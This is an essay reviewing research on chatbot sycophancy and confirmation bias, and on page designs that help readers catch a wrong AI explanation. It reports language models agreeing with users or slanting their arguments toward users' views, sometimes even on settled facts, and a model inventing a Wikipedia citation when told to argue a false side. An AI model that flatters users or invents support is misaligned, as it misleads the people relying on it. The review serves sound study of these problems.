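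Each belief appeared alongside its opposite, so a model that ignored the user's opinion and always answered yes or no would agree with the user half the time. When the prompt only stated a belief, models agreed with it 43% to 57% of the time, depending on the topic. When the prompt included an instruction, models gave the verdict it called for 63% to 84% of the time, sometimes even on settled facts. For example, a model asked to challenge the belief that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees could answer "no" and bring in spherical geometry.

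Adas and colleagues report a significant tendency to agree on four topics: climate change, freedom of speech, LGBT rights and the Second World War. This may overstate the evidence, because the 480 answers on each topic came from only 48 combinations of model and prompt, and a model that gives the same answer ten times adds little information after the first. If there were only 48 independent answers, even the highest rate, 0.565, would not differ significantly from chance.

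Another feature of the scoring hides some agreement. Gemini 3 Pro sided with the user in 50 percent of its answers and against the user in 42 percent, and it avoided a clear verdict in the rest. Among its clear verdicts, then, about 54 percent favoured the user. (The paper's discussion also names Claude Sonnet 4.5 as showing a significant effect, but its results show one only for Qwen 2.5 and GPT-5 Nano.)

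Some agreement with a user can be reasonable. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy, starts from the principle that a rational system should treat a user's opinion as evidence. That might justify a small shift on an uncertain question, but a shift would be hard to justify on a settled one, such as the sum of a triangle's angles.

The larger limitation is that we can't tell from a verdict which arguments came with it. A chatbot can tell two people "no" but give one of them three reasons to keep doubting the answer. Adas and colleagues noticed that models often left out opposing arguments on matters of opinion, but reported examples rather than a count.

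Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, listed 201 considerations bearing on 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger, and had a language model record which ones a chatbot raised. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised favoured what the user was already inclined to do. They then sent standard opening messages to 102 other models, including ones released in 2026, and every model raised more supporting considerations than opposing ones. The slant has not grown noticeably since 2024.

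So models seem to slant their arguments toward the user's beliefs more clearly than they slant their verdicts. But the two studies used different questions. Scoring both the verdict and the arguments in the same answers would show whether this is true.

### Talking to a chatbot that agrees

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on agreeing chatbots and political attitudes. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with agreeing chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and more certain of them, and conversations with disagreeing chatbots did the reverse.

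*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after talking to GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to validate their view, instructions to question it, or no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. A second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

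The effects were small. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeing chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeing chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly change extremity.

These results show reinforcement, but confirmation bias isn't needed to explain it. People moved 2.68 points toward a chatbot that agreed with them and 2.28 points toward one that didn't. Ordinary persuasion alone would produce equal shifts, and these differ by only 0.4 points. The comparison is rough because the two chatbots may not have argued equally well. People with extreme views also have little room to become more extreme, and someone the chatbot persuades to switch sides can look as extreme as before.

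The third experiment tested what made the agreeing chatbots effective. Some chatbots supplied facts, while others just validated or disagreed. Iyer reports that agreeing chatbots produced more extreme attitudes than disagreeing ones only when they supplied facts. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but validation alone had no detectable effect on extremity, which supports the explanation based on selected evidence.

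Tone may still matter a little. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers separately varied whether the information favoured the system and whether the chatbot's tone was sycophantic. One-sided information strongly affected attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected by either, perhaps because they could supply the missing arguments themselves.

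*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports three experiments on personal disputes with 2,405 people. After a single exchange with a sycophantic model, participants became more convinced that they were in the right. Such disputes rarely have a correct label, so this is only indirect evidence about news claims.

A chatbot that agrees with people may also change what they ask next. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had people research a controversial topic, such as student debt relief, and write a short essay. Each person's score was the percentage of their questions that favoured their view minus the percentage that went against it. Someone who asked three favourable questions and two unfavourable ones would score 20.

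In the first study, 115 people used a conventional search engine or a GPT-4 chatbot, both drawing on the same balanced set of 47 documents. The average score was 1.5 with the search engine and 15 to 16 with the chatbot. Full sentences may give people more room to express an opinion, as one participant did by calling American colleges "overpriced and greedy" in a question. The second study added chatbots that drew on one-sided documents and had instructions to take a side.

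| | Chatbot agreed | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness of questions (−100 to 100) | 42.9 | 15.6 | 12.3 |
| Shift toward the original view (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Extra agreement with a favourable article over an unfavourable one | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

The effect on questions was large, but the effect on attitudes is uncertain. The difference in attitude shift between the agreeing and neutral chatbots just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Sharma and colleagues also reused the neutral group from their first study, so chance did not assign people to all three columns at the same time. (The paper gives the size of the second study as 213 in one place and 223 in another. The groups add up to 223.)

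Even so, the questions suggest how the effect could build up. A reader who asks a slightly slanted question and gets a slanted answer may then ask a more slanted question, so that the reader's bias and the chatbot's reinforce each other.

People don't seem to notice when a chatbot is slanted towards their own views. Sharma and colleagues' participants did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one, but they recognised the bias of the disagreeing one. Rathje and colleagues likewise found that people saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. A reader who misses the slant won't discount agreeable facts, though the earlier table shows that she should.

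None of these experiments can fully separate what the chatbot selected from how the reader weighed it, because people with different views received different text. Researchers could separate the two by saving each conversation and running the interaction test on new readers, some who share the original user's belief and some who don't.

### When slanted advice brings people together

Conlon and Schwardmann's main result goes against the expectation that agreeing chatbots move people's views further apart. Their 1,510 American participants each faced ten of the 30 decisions. They indicated which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot's default opening message stated their leaning.

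Among people who decided alone, those leaning in opposite directions ended up about one standard deviation apart. Among people who talked with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, even though 62 percent of the chatbot's arguments favoured the user's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected the gap to grow.

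A reader who took every argument at face value and found them all equally strong would have moved further in the direction she already leaned. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that people expect chatbots to flatter them and discount the arguments accordingly. If a user usually hears six supporting arguments in ten, she can infer from an answer with only five that her position is weaker than usual. The conversations also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer, so the chatbot gave useful information despite its slant.

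The narrowing disappeared, however, when the chatbot was told to help people feel confident in their leaning and 77 percent of its arguments were supportive. The gap was still no larger than among people who decided alone. The chatbots' advice produced less narrowing among people who used AI less than weekly, which fits the idea that people learn to discount flattery through experience.

The results may differ from those of the number task because of what the chatbot left out. In Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations, more than a third of the arguments opposed the user's leaning, whereas a person guessing a number rule can go three rounds without seeing a sequence that breaks the guess. The decisions also differ from news claims, because people had often formed their leaning only moments before and many of the tasks concerned preferences. I expect ordinary chatbots to reinforce false beliefs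 mainly when the user's question leads to an answer with no counterargument, but nobody has yet tested this with fact-checked claims and measured beliefs.

### Fitting a correct explanation to the reader

If a model can choose arguments that fit a reader's mistaken belief, it might also be able to choose ones that help correct it. *MisinfoEval* (Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a simulated social media feed. People saw headlines and could click to see a verdict, usually with some supporting text. The verdict was always correct.

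The first phase used no personal details. Accuracy rose from 55 to 79 percent when people saw only the verdict, and from 52 to 94 percent when they also saw an explanation by GPT-4. But a generic sentence saying that an AI model had checked the claim raised accuracy to 91 percent, so most of the benefit may have come from making the verdict look more trustworthy.

In the second phase, GPT-4 tailored its explanations to the reader's age, gender, race, education and political outlook. One false story was about the arrest of Anthony Fauci, the American health official. The explanation for a young, conservative man without much education called the reader "mate" and acknowledged that someone might disagree with Fauci's advice, but pointed out that this didn't make Fauci part of a conspiracy.

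Gabriel and colleagues counted an explanation as fitted to a reader if it matched at least two of the reader's five characteristics, and none matched more than three. Among 157 participants, those with fitted explanations were right 85.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.7 percent for the others (p = 0.008). The paper describes the others' explanations in one place as not personalised and in another as misaligned, meaning written for a different sort of person. If they were misaligned, the gap could be due as much to bad fit lowering accuracy as to good fit raising it. Accuracy with ordinary GPT-4 explanations was 94 percent in the first phase, which gives some reason to suspect that bad fit did harm, although the participants and claims were different.

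The explanations were also tailored to readers' demographics rather than to their beliefs about the claim. If a young conservative man never believed that Fauci was arrested, an argument aimed at that belief doesn't apply to him. Tailoring to demographics can also introduce stereotypes. When Gabriel and colleagues changed only the reader's race in the instructions from white to Black, GPT-4 wrote less formally.

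GPT-4's explanations were sometimes faulty even when it had the right verdict. A master's student checked its explanations for all 373 headlines and found faulty reasoning in 24 percent of them. Readers might accept the right label for a wrong reason, as with the incorrect explanations in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with buildings.

Hsu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Evidence*, fitted explanations more directly to what a person believes. They represented a person's reasoning as a chain of situation, clue, thought, action and emotion, and built chains for people who believed a claim and people who didn't. The watermelon reader's chain might start with a childhood warning, followed by the clue that seeds swell in water and the thought that they would swell in her gut. It might end with her spitting the seeds out and feeling uneasy about any she swallowed. A correction based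 on this chain could explain why the seeds don't swell and block the gut, instead of stating only that they are safe.

GPT-4.1, playing readers who held the false belief, gave better ratings to explanations that used believers' chains. It rated qualities such as logic, completeness and empathy, as well as agreement. These ratings are a quick way to compare drafts, but a model playing a believer may be easier to persuade than a person who has held the belief since childhood. To find out whether the method corrects beliefs, researchers would need to ask real believers how likely the claim is to be true before and after reading, and compare the change with that produced by an ordinary explanation of the same length.

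## Designs that help readers catch a wrong explanation

Hsu and colleagues' method corrects a false belief only if the model already has the right verdict. When nobody knows in advance which explanations are wrong, the design has to help readers identify them. Designers have tried adding an argument for the other side, linking to sources and having the model express doubt.

A good remedy makes readers less likely to accept wrong answers without making them less likely to accept right ones. A banner reading "This chatbot is often wrong" might make the watermelon reader doubt the paragraph about swelling seeds, but if it made her doubt correct answers just as much, it would only have made her more suspicious. A test therefore needs to measure how often readers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The gap between these rates shows how well readers tell the two apart. It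 is 0 for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin, and 100 for someone who never makes a mistake.

### Arguments for both sides

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, 80 people each judged 20 claims that other people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. For each claim, ChatGPT received ten Wikipedia passages, judged whether the claim was true, and explained why. Its verdict was right 78 percent of the time. One group of 16 saw only this explanation. Other groups saw only the passages, both the passages and the explanation, or two ChatGPT explanations, the first arguing that the claim was true and the second that it was false.

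The table shows how often people gave the same answer as ChatGPT's single explanation, including people who never saw it.

| What people saw | Gave ChatGPT's answer when it was right (%) | Gave ChatGPT's answer when it was wrong (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 51 | 10 |
| One explanation | 87 | 65 | 22 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73 | 44 | 29 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 46 | 33 |
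| Passages and one explanation | 87 | 57 | 30 |

Compared with a single explanation, arguments for both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 21 points and of right answers by 14. Both differences were statistically significant, so this design widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers but did not meet the standard. It also did no better than the passages alone, although reading those took people about 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1 minute for a single explanation.

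Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. At these acceptance rates, arguments for both sides produce more correct judgements only if the model is right less than 60 percent of the time. With a model that is right 90 percent of the time, readers would be correct on about 82 percent of claims with one explanation and 71 percent with two. (This assumes that people would accept answers at the same rates from a better model.)

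About 42 percent of participants' comments described comparing the strength of the two arguments in a pair. Another 27 percent described pairs in which both explanations led to the same answer, sometimes because ChatGPT had not argued for the wrong side as instructed. Part of the benefit therefore came from these failures, and a more capable model might not give readers that clue.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, tested a version in which people could also question the model. They asked 192 people four questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave a probability for each of a question's two possible answers, talked to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then revised their probabilities. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Before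 the conversation, half the participants read one argument for each answer.

People who had read both arguments moved toward the model's answer by an average of 1.07 in log-odds, while people who hadn't read both moved by 1.60. Those shifts would raise a belief of 50 percent to 74 and 83 percent, respectively. An unbiased reader would move by 1.10 toward the answer of a source that is right three times in four, so the first group's average shift was about right and the second group's was too large.

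Better average movement did not produce a detectable gain in accuracy. People who read both arguments gave the correct final answer 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others and 75 percent for the model alone. An unplanned exploratory analysis found that they were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, with no sign of a matching loss when it was right. That would meet the standard, but the planned test of whether the arguments helped people separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones found no significant effect.

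The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate. The Brier score (the average squared error of a probability, where lower is better) was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. Recchia and colleagues point out that the model was usually right, which helped people who trusted it confidently. The average shift can look ideal even if some readers move much too far and others barely move.

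*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) compared arguments for both sides with the other kinds of explanation that chatbots now display. The researchers gave high-school graduates eight problems each from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could not solve the problems alone. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly.

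| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| An argument for it | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The full reasoning widened it as much as the arguments for and against did, and the summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Those arguments did produce the lowest acceptance of wrong answers,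 which matters most if mistakes do serious harm.

That advantage is uncertain. The paper's main text reports no significance tests, and its percentages are consistent with readers accepting 45 of 96 wrong answers when shown both arguments and 52 of 96 when shown the answer alone. Even if we treat every judgement as independent, the 95 percent interval for the effect of showing both arguments runs from a 21-point decrease in wrong answers accepted to a 7-point increase.

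### A debate between two models

Readers may notice weak arguments in a longer exchange that they would miss in a single pair of paragraphs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides of a claim for three rounds while the participant asked questions. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer. Participants judged each claim before and after the discussion.

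Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with the debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with the single adviser. For the adviser, the table shows the share of readers who ended up with the correct answer, split by whether the reader started out right or wrong and whether the explanation was right or wrong.

| | Adviser argued for the right answer | Adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
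| **Participant started out right** | 89.6% | 49.3% |
| **Participant started out wrong** | 74.7% | 18.9% |

The watermelon reader is in the bottom right cell, where about four in five people kept their mistake. The study had no group without an adviser, so we don't know how many people in that cell would have kept their mistake anyway. When the adviser disagreed with people, about 60 percent of them switched sides. That looks more like persuasion than resistance, although Rahman and colleagues write that agreement often reinforced people's beliefs and that disagreement often triggered resistance.

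The debate helped mostly by keeping people from abandoning correct answers. Among people who started out right, 12 to 20 percent switched to the wrong answer after a debate, depending on how confident they had been, compared with 27 to 41 percent after hearing from the single adviser. The debate was no better at correcting mistakes people were confident in. Of the people who were wrong and at least 70 percent confident, 33 percent corrected themselves after a debate and 42 percent after hearing from the single adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

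The single adviser was also a weak baseline, because it was wrong half the time. People accepted its position in 84 percent of sessions when it was right and 63 percent when it was wrong. At those rates, an adviser that was right more than about 70 percent of the time would have made people as accurate as the debate did. Recchia and colleagues make the same criticism of this research in general. They know of no published experiment in which human judges did better with a method like debate than with a leading modern model that argued for the answer it preferred.

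### When a second argument helps

Showing readers arguments for both answers helps if the argument for the correct answer is stronger. Two equally strong arguments would leave an unbiased reader of the watermelon question 60 percent confident of harm, the wrong answer. If the argument for harm has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the argument for safety has a ratio of 4, her confidence falls to 43 percent and she changes her answer. With the biased weights used earlier (1.5 and 0.5), the same two arguments would raise her confidence to 68 percent. Showing both arguments could therefore strengthen the mistaken belief of a reader this biased, though Gong and colleagues found no strong evidence of such an effect.

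Models can make the wrong side look as strong as the right one by inventing facts. One false claim in Si and colleagues' experiment was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins, when he actually ranked fifth. ChatGPT gave the correct rank when arguing against the claim, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT wrote that Wikipedia ranked him third. A reader who knew nothing about baseball had two confident paragraphs that cited Wikipedia for different ranks.

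Leaving out the verdict may also make readers less likely to accept right answers. If a model is right 78 percent of the time, for true and false claims alike, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. Readers who see only two opposing arguments lose that information, which may be why acceptance of right answers fell by 14 points in Si and colleagues' experiment. In the exam experiment, the answer stayed on the screen, and acceptance of right answers was 6 points lower with arguments for and against than with a one-sided argument. Recchia and colleagues' participants could ask the model for its answer, and they showed no clear drop either. These experiments differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

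It also matters whether readers can check the explanation. A link to the list of managers would have settled the question about Torre in seconds, but few people can check a paragraph about university-level physics. People who can already check an answer may not need the arguments. Among participants in the exam experiment who said they knew the answer to a problem, judgements were 80 percent correct with the model's answer alone and 61.5 percent correct with arguments for and against it. The paper doesn't give the size of these subgroups, so the difference may not be reliable.

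### Sources and evidence

Links to sources let readers check a model's claims without having to choose between two pieces of model-written text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people each answer eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, people saw an answer from an invented AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer included an explanation and whether it included three links.

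| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4 | 68.2 | 5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 76.9 | 3.0 |

The first gap is negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a trial run had got wrong, so the false answers often looked more plausible than the true ones. Links alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and the difference between those effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Links alone are therefore the clearest case of a remedy that met the standard. Adding an explanation to the links reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers.

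Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't open them and about 20 percent for those who had no links. If all three groups would otherwise have done equally well, a little under half of the benefit came from people who didn't open the links they had. Perhaps the links led them to think for longer. But people who open links may also be more careful in general, so these comparisons can't show what opening a link does.

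Putting the evidence on the same page makes people far more likely to read it. In *Show me the evidence* (January 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on eight claims or do more research. They could open two evidence documents without leaving the page. About 64 percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The topic and the five-minute time limit may also have contributed to these rates.

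One group in the experiment saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the system was uncertain, for example because the two documents conflicted. A third group saw only the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage.

| What came with the verdict and evidence | Used right verdicts (%) | Used wrong verdicts (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty percentage only | 72.8 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
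| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1 | 39.5 | 36.6 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4 | 32.1 | 39.3 |

The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had expected the explanations of uncertainty to reduce over-reliance, but some participants found them contradictory and confusing. Unlike in Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations of the verdict did not noticeably increase over-reliance, possibly because they pointed to specific passages that people could compare with the documents. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped. The gaps can't be compared with those in the other tables, because someone who chose to do more research had not necessarily rejected the verdict.

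Participants seem to have used explanations in place of some checking. Of those who saw only the percentage, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who had explanations. The researchers had removed the names of the documents' sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable each one was. Some trusted a document more because it contained statistics, though misleading pages can include them just as easily.

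### When checking goes wrong

The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment led to real pages that were mostly accurate. A source that seems to support a mistake may do harm. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each. After answering each question, the physicians saw an AI system's answer with citations, rated whether each citation supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

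When physicians were right at first and the system was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the system. They kept it in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one citation did. Apparent support was also linked to good decisions. Physicians who were wrong at first switched to the system's correct answer in 77 percent of cases with apparent support and 34 percent of cases without it.

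The numbers are small, and the study did not randomize whether the citations appeared to support the answer. Physicians who found the system's answer convincing may have read its citations more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. Still, the results suggest that citations help readers catch a wrong answer only when readers can see that the citations don't support it.

Letting people search for themselves doesn't necessarily help them catch a wrong explanation. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions each. Participants first saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Searching made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

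Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias because people took any support for part of an answer as support for its conclusion. That is plausible, but misleading search results could have the same effect. GPT-4 may get a question wrong because the easiest material to find supports the wrong answer, and a fair-minded searcher would find the same material. A researcher could test which explanation is right by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants that the model had given the opposite answer. If both groups found the same pages but each became more confident in the answer it had seen first, confirmation bias would be the better explanation.

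Half the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list made no significant difference to accuracy (73 percent with it, 74 percent without). Experts thought only about 40 percent of the questions were likely to be useful. A separate group of ten people who searched without any AI answer also scored 73 percent, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. This result is a reason to include a group without AI in any test, though ten people are too few to show that GPT-4's answers were useless.

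*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes in its review of other work that chatbots' citations can misrepresent a source or refer to one that doesn't exist, and that the best way to present sources is still unclear.

### Contradictions, warnings and feedback

Readers can catch some mistakes from the explanation alone. Theta's wrong answer about South America included the claim that more than two-thirds of the continent's people live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, or about half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. People accepted 69.7 percent of those answers, compared with 83.3 percent of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

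The contradictions occurred naturally, so the difference could come from the three questions involved. But Si and colleagues found something similar when they read participants' reasons. Among people who saw a wrong explanation and still answered correctly, about 41 percent noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. Software that highlights contradictions could make them easier to notice, but it wouldn't help with a wrong explanation that is consistent throughout, such as the story about swelling seeds.

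General warnings and lessons about AI's limits look less promising, and they don't show readers which answer to doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not work. It also cites a study in which a lesson about AI's limits reduced people's trust in AI in general but not the influence of specific false statements on their reasoning.

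More specific prompts may do better. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews research in which people relied less on a model that expressed doubt in the first person, and spotted flawed claims better when the system asked them questions that made them reason about its answer. However, lower reliance is not enough if people also reject more right answers. According to the review, people also tend to dislike designs that make them deliberate, even when those designs reduce over-reliance.

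Feedback lets people learn how much to trust a model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the correct answer after each question adjusted how much they relied on the model to match its record. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people as often as one that had been right four times in a row. Most people outside the laboratory get no feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot about watermelon seeds, for example, will probably never find out whether its answer was right.

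### A procedure for a designer

The evidence supports some parts of the following procedure better than others. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. Measure how often the model is right on the questions its readers ask, and decide how bad each kind of mistake would be. At the acceptance rates in Si and colleagues' experiment, arguments for both sides beat a single explanation if the model is right less than 60 percent of the time. If accepting a falsehood is three times as bad as rejecting a truth, the threshold rises to 82 percent.

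2. Ask readers what they think before they see anything else. During testing, some participants should skip this step, in case giving a first answer anchors people to it.

3. Show two or three short passages of evidence on the page itself, with the name of the publisher and a link to the original. Someone should check a sample to make sure that the passages are real and support what the model draws from them.

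4. Show the model's verdict only after the evidence, along with how often it is right on similar questions. The reason for this order is the freelancers' growing confidence in wrong answers they had already seen. Recchia and colleagues list delaying the system's answer among the proposed remedies for confirmation bias, but they did not test it.

5. Add the best argument on each side, at equal length, with each factual statement tied to a passage. If the model can't find a real argument for one side, the page should state this instead of including an invented one. When the model is unsure of its verdict, it may be better to show only the passages, as Si and colleagues suggest.

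6. Highlight any contradiction within the explanation or between the explanation and the passages. If the correct answer becomes known later, tell the reader.

Before release, the designer should test the page against simpler versions, including one with no help, one with only the verdict and one with only the evidence. The test must include enough wrong answers to measure how often participants accept them. Detecting a fall in that rate from 50 to 40 percent takes about 385 judgements of wrong answers for each version, and more if the same person makes several. The designer can then use the model's real error rate to calculate how accurate readers would be in ordinary use.

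Using an existing framework, Chanda and colleagues measured two further rates: how often people who were wrong switched to the system's right answer, and how often people who were right kept their answer when the system was wrong. Both were about 64 percent for the physicians. Neither rate covers the watermelon reader, because she and the chatbot make the same mistake. For people like her, the designer needs to measure how much more confident they become in the wrong answer and compare that with the change among people who see no explanation.

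Readers' helpfulness ratings are a poor substitute for these measures. In the exam experiment, people rated the one-sided argument helpful 83 percent of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation, but it also led them to accept the largest number of wrong answers.

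## Judging how strong a reported effect is

Suppose a new paper reports that a chatbot's explanations reinforced what people already believed. Its methods section will usually answer most of these questions:

1. Did the researchers record how likely each person thought the claim was before showing the explanation?
2. Did they directly test whether an explanation moved people who agreed with it further than people who didn't?
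3. Did they recruit enough people to detect that difference?
4. Did they use enough different claims?
5. Did they choose the test before seeing the results?
6. Did they measure beliefs again later, and do the people, claims and model resemble ordinary use?

If the answer to either of the first two is no, the paper may still show persuasion, but it can't show confirmation bias.

### Prior beliefs and direct tests

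A paper can use the term "confirmation bias" for something other than how people weigh evidence. Hsu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Is Explanation the Cure?*, asked people how accurate each news claim was, from −3 to 3, and how important its topic was, from 1 to 7. Following earlier work, they multiplied the two answers to get a confirmation-bias score. Someone who believes a claim on a topic she considers important gets a high score before she has read any evidence, so the score doesn't measure how she weighs it. The accuracy rating alone would measure prior belief.

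A common mistake with the second question is to conclude that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons so many studies of interactions appear to succeed.

The experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows how that reasoning can mislead. People who hadn't read arguments for both answers were significantly less accurate than the model alone (69 against 75 percent, p = 0.003), while people who had read them were not (73 percent, p = 0.37). These two comparisons are not enough to conclude that the arguments helped, and the direct test of whether they increased the gain in accuracy found no significant effect (p = 0.43).

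An explanation might significantly raise belief among people who already agreed with it but not among people who didn't. That pattern is evidence of confirmation bias only if the two groups' changes in belief differ significantly and the analysis includes people who changed their answers.

### How many people an interaction takes

Andrew Gelman (2023) explains why this difference is hard to detect in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Suppose half of *N* people see an explanation and the other half see nothing. Half of each group already agrees with what the explanation argues. Individual outcomes have a standard deviation of σ.

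The *main effect* is the average difference between people who saw the explanation and people who didn't. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

> √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The *interaction* is the explanation's effect on people who agree with it minus its effect on people who don't. Estimating it takes four averages, each from only a quarter of the sample, so its standard error is:

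> √(σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4) + σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The estimate of the interaction is therefore twice as noisy. Suppose the interaction is also half as large as the main effect. The explanation might move people who agree by 25 points and people who disagree by 15, for example, giving a main effect of 20 and an interaction of 10. Relative to its standard error, the interaction is then only a quarter as large as the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of *N*, so estimating the interaction as precisely for its size as the main effect takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

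If 45 people in a study see an explanation and 45 don't, *N* is 90. For the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, the effect must be 2.8 times its standard error. For a main effect, that is 2.8 × 2σ/√90, or about 0.59σ, slightly more than the 0.5σ that Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, called medium. Detecting an interaction half as large as that main effect would take 16 × 90 = 1,440 people, or 720 per group.

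With 90 people, the chance of detecting the interaction is about 10 percent. A significant result would also exaggerate the interaction's size, because only unusually large estimates reach significance in such a small study. In Gelman's simulation, the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true interaction.

The factor of 16 depends on the size of the interaction, as Gelman's examples show.

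| Effect on people who agree | Effect on people who disagree | Main effect | Interaction | Sample needed, compared with the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | The same |

The biased readers in the earlier examples, who gave congruent explanations a weight of 1.5 and others 0.5, match the middle row. Detecting their bias would take about 360 people if the main effect were 0.59σ. The bottom row describes people who completely ignore unwelcome explanations. The experiments covered so far give little reason to expect this. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, a guide for psychologists, likewise bases its recommendations on whether an effect shrinks, disappears or reverses in the second group.

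Unequal groups make the interaction estimate less precise. If only 20 percent of readers believe a false claim, the standard error of the interaction rises from 4σ/√N to 5σ/√N, and the factor of 16 becomes 25. This is a reason to choose claims on which people are evenly split. Showing each person some explanations she agrees with and some she doesn't also helps, because comparing her own responses removes differences between people.

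The factor multiplies the sample size needed to detect the main effect, which may be smaller than the sample a study used. Detecting a main effect of one standard deviation takes only about 31 people, so detecting an interaction half as large takes about 500.

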